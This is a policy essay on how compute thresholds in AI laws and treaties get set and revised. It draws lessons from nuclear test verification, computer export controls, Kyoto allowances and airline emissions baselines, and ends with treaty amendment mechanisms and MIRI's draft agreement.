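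There is much better evidence that jurisdictions copy thresholds from one another. The 10^26 figure went from a federal order to federal export controls and then into three state laws. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues confirm that California's law inspired the ones in New York and Illinois. They also expect early choices, such as which companies the rules cover, to shape California's approach for years, and warn that governments that act too soon may entrench ineffective policies. This evidence shows how a number spreads. It is reasonable to infer that copying also keeps the number in place, because the first state to change it would give companies a second definition to follow, and its legislators would have to explain why the others were wrong.

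There is also some evidence that disagreement over whether to raise or lower the European threshold has kept it in place. Erben and colleagues list reasons for both and say the choice depends on what regulators want the threshold to do. The French and German governments wanted a higher threshold for the sake of their firms. Covering today's equivalent of a 2023 frontier model would require a much lower one. When the arguments conflict like this, leaving the threshold alone is the easiest compromise. But the Commission has not publicly given this as its reason, and the pressure that Bertuzzi describes came mainly from one side.

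A simpler factor, lack of publicity, may also have helped the thresholds last in both places. The news covers a hacked company, but not a model that falls just below a threshold and whose developer never files a report. Newsom's order and the experts' recommendations concentrated on widely seen failures. This too is a guess about motives, but it would explain how California could reconsider so much of its AI law within two months while apparently leaving the compute threshold alone.

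### The case for waiting

Delay in revising a threshold can be useful, because developers plan far ahead and frequent changes make planning harder. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer typically plans the infrastructure for a large model 3 to 12 months before training, and the training itself takes 2 to 6 months. Over the longest such period, 18 months, a twice-yearly review could change the threshold three times. A company might budget for a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP while the threshold was 10^26, then find before training ended that the threshold had been lowered and it had to carry out a full set of risk assessments.

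Waiting also gives officials time to discover that a proposed change was wrong. In 2025, the expert advice was to raise the European threshold to 10^26. If Anthropic's later claim is right, that threshold would have missed most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and the Commission would have had to designate each dangerous one separately. By leaving the threshold unchanged, the Commission probably kept the strongest of them under the presumption. Nothing suggests that it foresaw this, so the case is better evidence of how quickly expert advice can go out of date than of the Commission's good judgement.

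The argument for waiting to revise the threshold is stronger in Europe than in California. The Commission can deal with a model that the threshold misclassifies while it considers changing the threshold. Californian officials have no such power over a model below their threshold, so a dangerous one can stay outside the law until the legislature acts.

Leaving a threshold unchanged is also not enough to make it predictable. Since the summer of 2025, developers in Europe have known that the Commission might move the threshold, but not when or how far. A firm planning a model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP has had to allow for the threshold either moving or staying at 10^25. If the Commission had announced in September 2025 that it would keep the threshold at 10^25 until a fixed date, and published what evidence would lead it to revise the figure, the firm could have planned with more confidence.

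## What happened when earlier agreements and controls rested on bad baselines?

Nobody has yet corrected a compute threshold in an AI law, so the best evidence on how such corrections go comes from other fields. Governments have used faulty numbers or measurements to limit nuclear tests, computer exports, national carbon emissions and airline emissions. They fixed one of these faults within months, but another lasted 25 years after the first clear evidence of it.

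### A nuclear limit and the wrong rock

On 3 July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Measurement played little part in the choice of 150. As van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Measurement became a problem when the United States tried to check whether Soviet tests stayed under the limit.

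American analysts relied on seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explains how they turned a recording into a yield. They calculated a magnitude, m, from the size of the waves at many stations, and then used the formula

m = a + b log Y

Here Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that analysts had fitted to explosions of known yield. Nearly all of those explosions were American tests in Nevada or French tests in the Sahara.

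Those tests supplied the baseline measurements, which were unrepresentative because of the rock under Nevada. The rock deep below the Nevada site is hot and absorbs much of the seismic waves' energy. Below the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the rock is cold and solid and transmits the waves strongly. A Soviet explosion therefore produced a higher magnitude than a Nevada explosion of the same yield, by about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

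That small difference matters because the magnitude scale is logarithmic. The US government kept its values of a and b secret, but *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives log Y = 1.25m − 4.95 for large explosions, or m = 3.96 + 0.8 log Y. If the magnitude is too high by d, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(1.25d). An error of 0.3, about 5% of the magnitude of a 150-kiloton test, makes the estimate 2.4 times the true yield, and an error of 0.4 makes it 3.2 times the true yield.

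Analysts could subtract a correction from the magnitude, but the correction had to be large enough. The table shows the result of applying Evernden and Marsh's formula to a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons.

| True difference in magnitude between the sites | Estimated yield with no correction | Estimated yield with a correction of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 356 kilotons | 200 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 411 kilotons | 231 kilotons |
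| 0.45 | 548 kilotons | 308 kilotons |

American officials had evidence of the problem well before they negotiated the treaty. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave an estimated yield of 300 kilotons.

### Fourteen years of disputed yields

Both countries began observing the 150-kiloton limit in 1976. The US Air Force's monitoring centre soon reported Soviet tests far above it, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting. But it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests, so it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. According to Evernden and Marsh, the government adopted a correction of 0.2 magnitude units when the evidence pointed to at least 0.40. On their figures, a legal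 test at the limit would have been estimated at about 267 kilotons.

The low correction reduced the risk of missing a violation but raised the risk of reporting one that hadn't happened. During the 1980s the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that, depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. About as many American tests did when measured the same way. This would be expected if both countries obeyed the limit but tested right up to it, because random error puts about half of the estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion above 150. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues used a correction of 0.35 and got an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest Soviet explosions at the Kazakhstan site between 1976 and 1986.

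Some experienced seismologists still disagreed about the size of the correction. In a letter to Physics Today, *Nuclear Test Estimates Yield Criticism* (1988), three of them accused Evernden and Marsh of selecting evidence from one extreme. They cited an experiment in eastern North America that was hard to reconcile with even a correction as large as 0.25, and argued that nobody could accurately estimate yields at a site that had no explosions of known size. Evernden and Marsh replied with a newer measurement of 0.45, plus or minus 0.05, from stations near the Soviet site.

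The largest explosions in Kazakhstan grew markedly about two years into the treaty, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* treated this as grounds for suspicion. An error in the correction couldn't explain the growth, because it would affect every test at a site equally. If the earlier tests had been at the limit, the later ones must have been above it, but nobody had shown that the earlier tests were at the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment also noted that explosions there had followed a similar pattern just before the treaty, and that the Soviet Union might simply have moved its larger tests from its Arctic site.

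To remove any error that their methods shared, analysts needed a few Soviet explosions whose yields they knew. Averaging more measurements would not have resolved the dispute. If three independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of two, combining them narrows the random error to a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5, but leaves any error that all three share.

To improve yield estimates, the treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two tests for each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. The US Senate held back from ratifying partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately, which delayed the exchange of data that would have improved the estimates.

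President Reagan wanted to measure yields on site instead, with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from one end, and the speed at which it shortens gives the yield. But misjudging the cable's distance from the bomb by a metre changes the estimate for a 150-kiloton explosion by about 50 kilotons.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests. The first test was in Nevada on 17 August (Reagan Library, 1988). According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measurements put its yield at between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Soviet seismologists put it at 140, and American officials insisted that the test was legal. The second test was at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.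 In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) used seismic waves to calculate its yield as 113 kilotons.

In February 1990 the Bush administration's report to Congress did not repeat the charge of "likely" violations, but it still claimed that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate consented to ratification that September, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates ratification to 11 December, 14 years after the limit took effect and 25 years after the Alaskan test.

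Van der Vink and Paine believe the main harm was a long delay to a complete ban on nuclear testing. They blame a conflict of interest, since the agencies that judged whether a treaty could be verified also opposed further limits on testing. Neither man was neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which ran seismic stations in the Soviet Union and sued the government for test data, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. But their view has good support from a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that some people in government liked CORRTEX precisely because it couldn't monitor a complete ban. Statistical studies at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, found Soviet testing consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. So the faulty formula probably did its damage by weakening trust in a limit that both sides were keeping.

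### When ordinary computers overtook the export limits

American controls on computer exports are an earlier case of regulation by computing power. For decades, exporters needed a licence to sell fast computers to countries such as Russia and China. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed these controls repeatedly from the late 1990s.

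GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) explains that in 1996 the executive branch dropped the licence requirement for most sales to civilian buyers and left exporters to decide whether a buyer was military. In 1997 exporters sold several fast computers without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military buyer in China. A better speed threshold alone would not have prevented those sales, because the failure was in identifying the buyer.

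Congress responded with two requirements in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling computers above a set speed to countries of concern, and GAO reported 938 such proposed exports in 1999. The president also had to send Congress a report justifying any change in the controls. The report had to cover whether foreign suppliers sold comparable machines, what military uses the faster machines might have, and how those uses would affect national security. *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56* includes a 60-day period for congressional review, not counting days when Congress has adjourned for good.

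This slowed the executive branch but didn't stop it. In July 1999 it announced plans to raise the thresholds, which had last changed in January 1996. GAO reports that the licence threshold for countries like Russia and China rose to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000. It then rose to 85,000, and in January 2002 President Bush announced an increase to 190,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The rise from 28,000 to 190,000 was nearly sevenfold in about 17 months, or a doubling every six months, much faster than chips were improving at the time.

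Part of the reason was that officials were planning for machines about to go on sale. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, a news report on the review, the president's administration argued for the 2002 increase on the grounds that it expected computers with 32 Intel processors to become widely available within months. It also pointed out that a country could link many small computers into a cluster as powerful as a supercomputer. Updating the limit more often would not have solved this second problem, because a buyer could keep each machine below the limit and still exceed it with all of them together.

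GAO concluded that the 2002 increases "were not adequately justified". The president's report focused on how easily other countries could get such computers, and GAO wanted a fuller analysis. GAO had also doubted the evidence on availability in its 1998 testimony *Export Controls*. It reported then that American manufacturers had not lost sales to foreign competitors in the restricted countries, and that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not freely available there from foreign sources.

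If a computer is so widely available that a licence requirement no longer keeps it from anyone, that is a good reason to drop the requirement, but it doesn't show that the computer has become harmless. If the original purpose was to make weapons design harder, a higher limit serves that purpose only if computers between the old and new limits don't help much with weapons. The law required the president to examine this, and raising the limit without doing so is better described as weakening the control than as recalibrating it.

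In 2006 the government changed the metric from MTOPS to "weighted teraflops". GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the president had not fully addressed what the 1998 act required. Even a better measure of computer speed can't show how fast a computer must be to be dangerous.

The harm from errors in either direction is hard to measure. When the limit was too low, firms and officials spent time on sales of ordinary machines. If officials raised it too far, foreign weapons programmes got useful computers sooner, and outsiders can't measure how much that helped them. Even the last MTOPS limit was soon trivial. One of today's A100 chips is rated at over a thousand times as many operations per second as the 2002 threshold, although the two ratings don't count operations in quite the same way.

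### Kyoto's allowances for a vanished economy

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012, mostly relative to their 1990 emissions. Each country received allowances called assigned amount units. According to the campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2012), each unit permitted one tonne of emissions, and countries could carry unused units into the next period or sell them to other countries.

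Russia and Ukraine agreed to keep their emissions at the 1990 level. But both countries' emissions had peaked in the late 1980s and dropped sharply in the early 1990s, when the Soviet economy collapsed (Victor et al., 2001). A country that had emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and now emitted 60 million a year would receive 200 million surplus allowances over the five years without doing anything for the climate. Critics called such allowances "hot air".

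Negotiators could have found this fault without waiting for new data. Carbon Market Watch (2013) objects that they chose 1990 as the baseline in 1997, when the collapse was already plain. The Climate Action Network's *Time to Get Rid of All That Hot Air* attributes the surplus to a bad forecast of these countries' later emissions. Perhaps negotiators expected a faster recovery. But the surplus also gave Russia a reason to join, and Russian officials knew it. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warned during later talks that cancelling the surplus against Russia's will might drive Russia out of the treaty. If the allowances were partly a payment for joining, a later correction took back part of that payment.

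By the time governments met in Doha in December 2012, the surplus had reached about 13 billion units, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Doha on AAUs*. The group calculated that countries with Kyoto targets could have met them until 2026 while doing almost nothing, if they used the whole surplus.

The Doha conference restricted the surplus but did not abolish it. Countries that stayed out of the second period, as Russia did, could not sell their surplus units to countries taking part, and several governments promised not to buy any. To stop a new surplus from forming, the amendment also tied allowances for 2013–2020 to more recent emissions by cancelling any allowance above a country's 2008–2010 average. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan fought this rule hard because it removed the benefit of choosing a weak target.

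This took 15 years, and ratification delayed the Doha amendment's entry into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed. I4CE, a French climate economics institute, thought the Doha decisions had reduced the effect of the surplus but might not have been enough, because countries could still carry over up to 7 billion units.

The surplus probably did much less damage to the climate than its size suggests. An unused allowance adds no emissions, and Carbon Market Watch's *Empty targets* (2019) counted 14.1 billion units from the first period still available seven years after it ended. Buyers' promises and the limits on sales seem to have kept most of them out of use. But the group noted that the Doha rules did not specify what would happen to the units after 2020, which left the problem to the next round of negotiators.

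### The airlines' baseline and the pandemic

In 2016 the members of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, agreed to a scheme called CORSIA. From 2021, airlines would have to offset international emissions above a baseline by paying for reductions elsewhere. The baseline was to be the average of emissions in 2019 and 2020.

According to the trade association Airlines for America (2020), the negotiators averaged two years of emissions so that a local disruption, such as a volcanic eruption that closed airspace, would not distort the baseline much. Averaging halves the effect of one bad year. If an eruption cuts one year's emissions by 2%, the baseline is only 1% too low, but a 60% fall still leaves it 30% too low.

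The pandemic caused a fall of about that size in 2020. ICAO's *CORSIA and Covid 19* describes a sharp decline compared with pre-pandemic forecasts. Under the agreed rule, airlines would have had to pay for offsets while flying well below their 2019 level.

ICAO could act quickly because the resolution governing CORSIA already allowed adjustments. According to International Airport Review, these could address any "inappropriate economic burden" and unforeseen events that threatened the scheme. On 30 June 2020 ICAO's Council replaced the average with 2019 emissions alone as the baseline for 2021–2023, as the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, had asked. In *ICAO Council Bows to Aviation Industry Request*, the Environmental Defense Fund objected that the Council was rewriting the rules for the industry.

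Airlines wanted to keep 2019 emissions alone as the baseline after 2023, and the industry requested this in a 2022 ICAO working paper. ICAO records that the 54 members of the African Civil Aviation Commission supported the same baseline. After the scheme's first periodic review, that year's Assembly chose 85% of 2019 emissions, starting in 2024. The law firm HFW notes in *Sustainable Aviation Adjusted CORSIA Baseline from 2024 onwards* that airlines must therefore buy more offsets than under 2019 alone but fewer than under the original average.

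The table compares the baselines using simple numbers. It sets 2019 emissions at 100 and assumes that negotiators in 2016 expected 104 for 2020, whereas the actual figure was 40.

| Baseline | Value | Offsets due if emissions are 90 | If 100 | If 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average that negotiators expected | 102 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2019 alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 85% of 2019 | 85 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
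| Average as it turned out | 70 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Given these numbers, Airlines for America reasonably argued in 2020 that a baseline of 2019 emissions alone came close to what countries had intended. It was even slightly stricter than the intended baseline, because forecasters had expected emissions to rise in 2020. Judged by the level of the baseline, the Council's decision was a recalibration.

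Using the 2019 level also gave airlines relief, because they owed nothing during their recovery while their emissions stayed below it. ICAO's stated goal was carbon-neutral growth from 2020, and a government that took this literally could have argued for keeping that year's lower emissions as the baseline. The adjustment clause favoured airlines, too. "Inappropriate economic burden" is a reason to loosen a baseline that is too strict, but not to tighten one that is too lenient. If a boom in 2020 had made the baseline too high, it is very unlikely that airlines would have asked the Council to lower it.

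The 2022 decision is harder to describe as relief. Countries knew by then how the pandemic had changed air travel, and they chose a baseline stricter than the airlines wanted and well below the one negotiators had expected in 2016. Transport & Environment's *UN body ICAO hails empty goal and cheap offsetting scheme* still saw industry pressure behind the decision, and complained that CORSIA would address less than a third of international aviation emissions by 2030. That criticism concerns the whole scheme, including the countries that don't apply it. The 85% baseline looks like a compromise between the two baselines that the sides could defend.

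The compromise does create demand for offsets. CAPA's *IATA reports offsetting demand of up to 214m tonnes of CO2* (2026) puts that demand at 170 to 215 million tonnes for 2024–2026, but only about 43 million eligible units have reached the market so far. The baseline is still in dispute, and ICAO records that China proposed revising it again at the 2025 Assembly.

European law required the Commission to assess CORSIA by July 2026 and to propose wider European rules if it found the scheme too weak. Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes To Extend EU ETS To International Flights Beyond Europe* (2026) reports that on 17 July the Commission proposed extending the EU's carbon market, from 2029, to many flights leaving Europe. When outsiders lose confidence in a scheme, they can set up a rival to it, though we can't tell how far CORSIA's changed baselines influenced this proposal.

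### Which faults got fixed quickly?

The delays differ enormously, even if one allows for uncertainty about when each fault became visible.

| Case | When the fault showed | Main correction | Who gained from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test limit | 1965, in Alaska | Partial in 1977; joint tests in 1988 and ratification in 1990 | The Soviet Union and supporters of a test ban |
| Computer exports | Repeatedly, as machines improved | Several increases from 1999; new metric in 2006 | Computer manufacturers |
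| Kyoto allowances | By 1997 | Restrictions in 2012, in force in 2020 | Countries that wanted stricter climate policy |
| Airline baseline | Spring 2020 | 2019 alone in June 2020; 85% in 2022 | Airlines in 2020, their critics partly in 2022 |

Officials may correct a number faster when the correction helps the industry they regulate, but that explains only some of these cases. It fits the airline decision of 2020, the later computer increases and the slow progress on Kyoto. It doesn't fit the nuclear case, where a better formula would have helped the party under suspicion but still took many years. The 2022 decision doesn't fit well either, since ICAO's members took only a little over two years to choose a stricter baseline than the airlines had asked for.

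The evidence better supports the view that corrections came quickly when the people who controlled the number wanted them. The president could raise the export limits and wanted to. ICAO's members had a clause that let them change the baseline and a review that made them reconsider it. The US government controlled the seismic formula, and many of its officials did not want to lose an argument against further test limits. Under Kyoto, the countries that held the surplus could threaten to leave. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, though, and these are all well-known failures, while a number that officials corrected quietly would attract less attention.

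Each case resembles a different kind of AI threshold. The nuclear case is most like a treaty that relies on test scores or outsiders' estimates of compute. Epoch AI's score-based estimates of training compute were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, not far from the factor of two that American officials quoted for Soviet yields. Such estimates could also be wrong in the same direction for all of a country's developers, if they train differently from the firms whose models were used to fit the curve. One government could then wrongly accuse another of breaking a limit. As at Semipalatinsk, having both sides verify the compute of even a few models would help more than another round of estimates.

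CORSIA most closely resembles a rule that limits the pace of AI progress relative to a past trend. Its negotiators averaged two years and still got a misleading baseline. A treaty that averaged AI progress over 2024 and 2025 would have the same weakness, especially since METR suspects that some recent years were unusual. Kyoto is a weaker match, because current AI laws don't give companies allowances that they can save or sell. If a future treaty did divide a compute budget among countries in proportion to their use in some past year, those with a generous share would have the same reason as Russia to defend that year as the baseline.

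The export controls are the closest match for the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, since both count computing power and work less well as hardware improves. But the AI thresholds are harder to revise, because there are reasons to raise them and reasons to lower them, whereas faster ordinary computers gave officials one obvious direction to move the export limit. If the European Commission raised its threshold only because too many models now exceed it, GAO's complaint about the computer limits would apply again, because the number of such models doesn't show what any of them can do.

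## How can a treaty change its own numbers without being renegotiated?

A legislature can change a threshold over a minority's objections, but no legislature has authority over the parties to a treaty. By default, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Suppose half the parties to an AI treaty accepted a new limit of 10^23 FLOP and the other half kept the old limit of 10^24. The first half would owe the lower limit only to one another and could not demand it from the rest. Collecting acceptances is also slow. The Doha amendment to the Kyoto Protocol took eight years to get enough of them to enter into force.

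A state bound by a bad number might instead argue that circumstances have changed. Article 62 of the Convention allows this only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, the parties did not foresee the change, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. International courts have nearly always rejected the argument. The International Court of Justice rejected Iceland's claim in 1973, in a dispute over fishing limits, and Hungary's in 1997, in a dispute over dams on the Danube. One exception was in 1998, when the European Court of Justice accepted that the European Community could suspend trade concessions to Yugoslavia after it had broken up in war.

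The Hungarian case suggests that an outdated compute limit would be hard to escape this way. Hungary pointed to new environmental knowledge, but the Court answered that such developments were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty already had clauses that let the parties take account of them. Everyone who drafts a compute limit now foresees that algorithms will improve. Even a successful plea would only let a state suspend or leave the treaty, without giving the other parties a better number.

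However, the Vienna Convention's amendment rules apply only where a treaty doesn't set its own, and drafters have found several ways to set them.

### How the ozone treaty adjusts its limits

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) separates *adjustments*, which change the limits on chemicals it already controls, from *amendments*, which add new chemicals. An adjustment goes through these steps:

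1. At least every four years, the parties assess the existing limits, using reports from panels of scientific, technical and economic experts.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
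4. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the United Nations circulates the official notice.

The double majority lets a small group block an adjustment. If 100 developing countries and 40 others vote, an adjustment needs 94 votes in total and a majority in each group, so 20 of the 40, one-seventh of all voters, can stop it. The original rule instead required the majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, so a few large consumers could block a change. A later amendment replaced this requirement with the two group majorities, according to the text published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

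The parties have used the procedure to change the treaty drastically. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the late 1990s. In London in 1990 they adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

The London meeting also shows how much time an adjustment saves. The parties adopted adjustments there on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment adopted at the same meeting, which added new chemicals, needed ratifications and did not take effect until August 1992. Later adjustments were about as quick. Those adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), and the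 Copenhagen adjustments took ten months.

Many adjustments are small. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces the words "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in the formula for HCFCs, chemicals that manufacturers used as substitutes for CFCs. The parties can also correct the figure for how much damage each chemical does to the ozone layer. In 1995 they lowered the figure for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. The equivalent in an AI treaty would be correcting how inspectors count operations.

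The procedure can also loosen limits. In 2018 the parties allowed a few minor uses of HCFCs, such as servicing old fire-protection equipment, to continue after the main phase-out date. But nearly all adjustments have tightened limits, partly because scientists found that the damage was worse than they had thought while manufacturers were finding substitutes. Under an AI treaty, a company that wanted to train a larger model would have no such substitute.

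An AI treaty that copied this division could lower a training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP by adjustment. If the danger moved from training to inference, the parties might need an amendment, since they would be controlling something new. Drafters could avoid needing an amendment by listing inference compute as a controlled quantity from the start, even if they set no limit on it yet.

### Treating silence as consent

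Shipping treaties face a different obstacle, because many governments never act on amendments. The 1960 convention on safety at sea required two-thirds of its parties to accept an amendment. Governments adopted several rounds of amendments, but none got enough acceptances. The 1974 convention that replaced it introduced *tacit acceptance* for its technical rules, which means an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object beforehand.

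Under both rules, about a third of the parties can block a change, but tacit acceptance counts governments that do nothing as accepting the change instead of blocking it. Suppose a treaty has 150 parties, of which 80 accept a change, 10 object and 60 never reply. Under the old rule the change fails, because it needs 100 acceptances. Under tacit acceptance it passes, because fewer than a third have objected.

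MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, uses the same method. Governments have at least ten months to object to a change in its technical annexes. These changes can be substantial. In October 2008 the members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, agreed to cut the sulphur allowed in ship fuel from 4.5% to 3.5% in 2012 and to 0.5% in 2020. The new rules took effect in July 2010.

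The 2020 date depended on a review of whether refineries could supply enough clean fuel. If they couldn't, the date would move to 2025. The IMO's own study found there would be enough, but a rival study for oil and shipping groups predicted a shortage. In 2016 governments accepted the IMO's study and kept the date. If the industry had supplied the only study, the cut might well have come five years later.

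MARPOL's opt-out would transfer badly to AI. A government that objects to a change in time is not bound by it, even if everyone else is. This matters less at sea, because ships must meet the standards of the countries whose ports they visit. But a limit meant to stop anyone from building a catastrophic AI system fails if one capable country opts out.

A few governments can also block a change to MARPOL if their fleets make up half of the world's shipping tonnage. An AI treaty might similarly weight objections by each country's share of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or under 6%. Such a rule would probably let the United States, but not China, block a change alone, so China would have little reason to sign.

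### A broad ban with a list that can change

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its annexes, which include the lists of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. A party proposes a change, the head of the treaty organisation evaluates it, and the 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the full conference of parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. An approved change normally binds all parties after 180 days. A full amendment is far harder to pass because a single negative vote defeats it.

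The parties first used this procedure to change the lists after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The agent was missing from Schedule 1, the list with the strictest controls. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions that October, and Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, made its own proposal. Even with the attack as a stimulus, the conference took until November 2019, about 20 months, to adopt both proposals by consensus. The additions took effect in June 2020.

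Novichok was illegal even before it was listed, because the Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. The schedules mainly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check, so the outdated list weakened inspection but not the ban. An AI treaty could likewise prohibit dangerous systems in general terms and use a compute threshold to decide which projects to inspect. The ban would still cover a dangerous system trained below the threshold, though officials would have to prove the danger some other way.

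### Formulas, expiry dates and scheduled reviews

*Indexing* means that a number follows a formula, so nobody has to vote on each change. The 1999 Montreal Convention on airline liability indexes the amount an airline must pay for a passenger's death or injury regardless of fault. Every five years, ICAO calculates inflation since the last revision. If it exceeds 10%, the amount rises to match unless a majority of the parties disapprove. The amount was originally 100,000 units of an international reserve currency, and it rose to 113,100 in 2009, 128,821 in 2019 and 151,880 in 2024. It did not rise after the 2014 review because inflation had stayed below 10%.

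Consumer prices work well as the input to an index because statisticians collect them constantly and they rarely change sharply within a year. The compute needed for a given AI capability is harder to measure and can fall suddenly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still suggests something close to an index. Officials would lower the limit when a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than any model before it. They would use a broad set of tests and leave a substantial safety margin, because the tests are imprecise.

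A single unusual year can make such an index wrong in both directions. Suppose that at the end of each year, treaty officials measure how much compute a reference capability needs, assume the latest rate of decline will continue, and set the limit for the end of the following year. The compute needed usually falls threefold a year, but in year 2 a breakthrough makes it fall thirtyfold. The table compares an index that uses only the latest year's rate with one that averages the last four.

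| End of year | Actual fall that year | Correct limit (FLOP) | Index using one year | Index using four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 30× | 1.1 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^23 (10 times too high) | 1.1 × 10^23 (10 times too high) |
| 3 | 3× | 3.7 × 10^21 | 3.7 × 10^20 (10 times too low) | 2.1 × 10^21 (1.8 times too low) |
| 4 | 3× | 1.2 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 6.9 × 10^20 (1.8 times too low) |

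Neither version accounts for the breakthrough when it happens. The one-year index then lowers the limit as if the breakthrough would repeat, and overshoots by a factor of ten. The four-year average has a much smaller error, but the error lasts until the unusual year drops out of the window. If a cap let the one-year index lower the limit by at most fivefold a year, the limit would never be too low, but it would still be about six times too high at the end of year 3.

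An *expiry date* gives each party a reason to negotiate, because if they do nothing, they lose the whole rule. But they may negotiate too slowly. START I, the American-Soviet treaty on nuclear arms, expired in December 2009, and inspections stopped for 14 months until its successor took effect in February 2011. Expiry also strengthens the party that would rather have no limit, because it only has to wait.

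An AI treaty could provide that its limit falls to a much lower figure on a fixed date unless the parties agree on a new one. Developers would then press for a decision, since delay would hurt them. The sulphur rule worked somewhat like this, with a stricter limit due to take effect in 2020 unless the review found a fuel shortage.

*Scheduled reviews* require the parties to reconsider the number but not to change it. Their value depends on how often they happen. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's central guess, a limit becomes ten times too high between yearly reviews. With a review every two months, it would become only about 1.5 times too high, but the evidence would rarely be good enough to show so small a change.

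### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed treaty text for AI comes from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a complete agreement in which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Its general ban covers artificial superintelligence, defined as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much compute such a system would need, the draft also has numerical limits:

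- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for further training of a model that already existed when the agreement took effect.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs advance approval and takes place under inspection, using only methods on an approved list.
- Training below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission.

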